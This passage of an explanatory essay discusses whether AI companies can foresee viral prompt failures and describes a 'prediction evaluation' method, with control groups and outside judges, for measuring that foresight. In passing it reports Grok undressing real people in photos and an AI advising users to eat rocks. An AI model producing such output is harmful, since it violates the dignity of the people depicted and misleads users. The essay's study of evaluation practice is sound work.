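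The evidence supports this objection where a fault was foreseeable and easy to find. Twenty requests could have exposed Grok's behavior, and a larger version of Twitter's own test could have exposed the cropping bias. But requiring companies to find every failure before the public does would prevent any release, because no finite number of clean runs proves that a failure can't happen. Rumman Chowdhury, an evaluation expert, calls the companies' task "mountainous". A more practical rule would require companies to test for any serious failure they could reasonably name in advance, which would include undressing real people but perhaps not advising users to eat rocks.

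### Predicting kinds of prompts

Even if nobody can predict the next trend, companies could arguably follow such a rule by predicting only the kind of prompt. Hardly anyone would have guessed that a question about a car wash 50 meters away would become famous, but a test about errands could include many objects that the user has to bring along. The missing photo is an example of an even simpler kind, requests that refer to something the user has not supplied.

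This reply is convincing only if testers can name the kinds before the failures become public. People had already identified undressing people in photos, bias in image cropping and questions about missing images as problems before the trends began. Other kinds may seem obvious only in hindsight. Google's testers might not have chosen satirical pages on subjects with few serious sources from the thousands of kinds available, even though it was easy to say after the rocks answer that they should have. Testing the right kind may also still miss a failure, since a harmless rewording of the prompt can raise the failure's probability from almost zero to more than a quarter.

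Chan's proposed method for measuring foresight could be adapted to trends. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer sees the results of some tests, predicts the results of others without running them, and has a judge grade the predictions. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

A company could file a list of the kinds of prompts it expects its model to fail on, with a forecast failure rate for each. After a year, an outside judge could count how many viral prompt failures the list had covered. The categories would have to be narrow, because one like "unusual requests" would cover almost everything. A control group without the company's knowledge of the model could write a list of the same length, and comparing the two would show whether that knowledge had helped.

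One year would provide little evidence. If the list covered seven of ten viral failures, the true share for similar trends could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The judge would also see only the failures that became public, so a company that used its list to fix problems before release might get a worse score. To avoid this, the judge would have to count the failures the company found and fixed on its own, which would require access to its internal test records. Chan also acknowledges that a developer might do just as well by skipping the predictions and running a wider range of tests.
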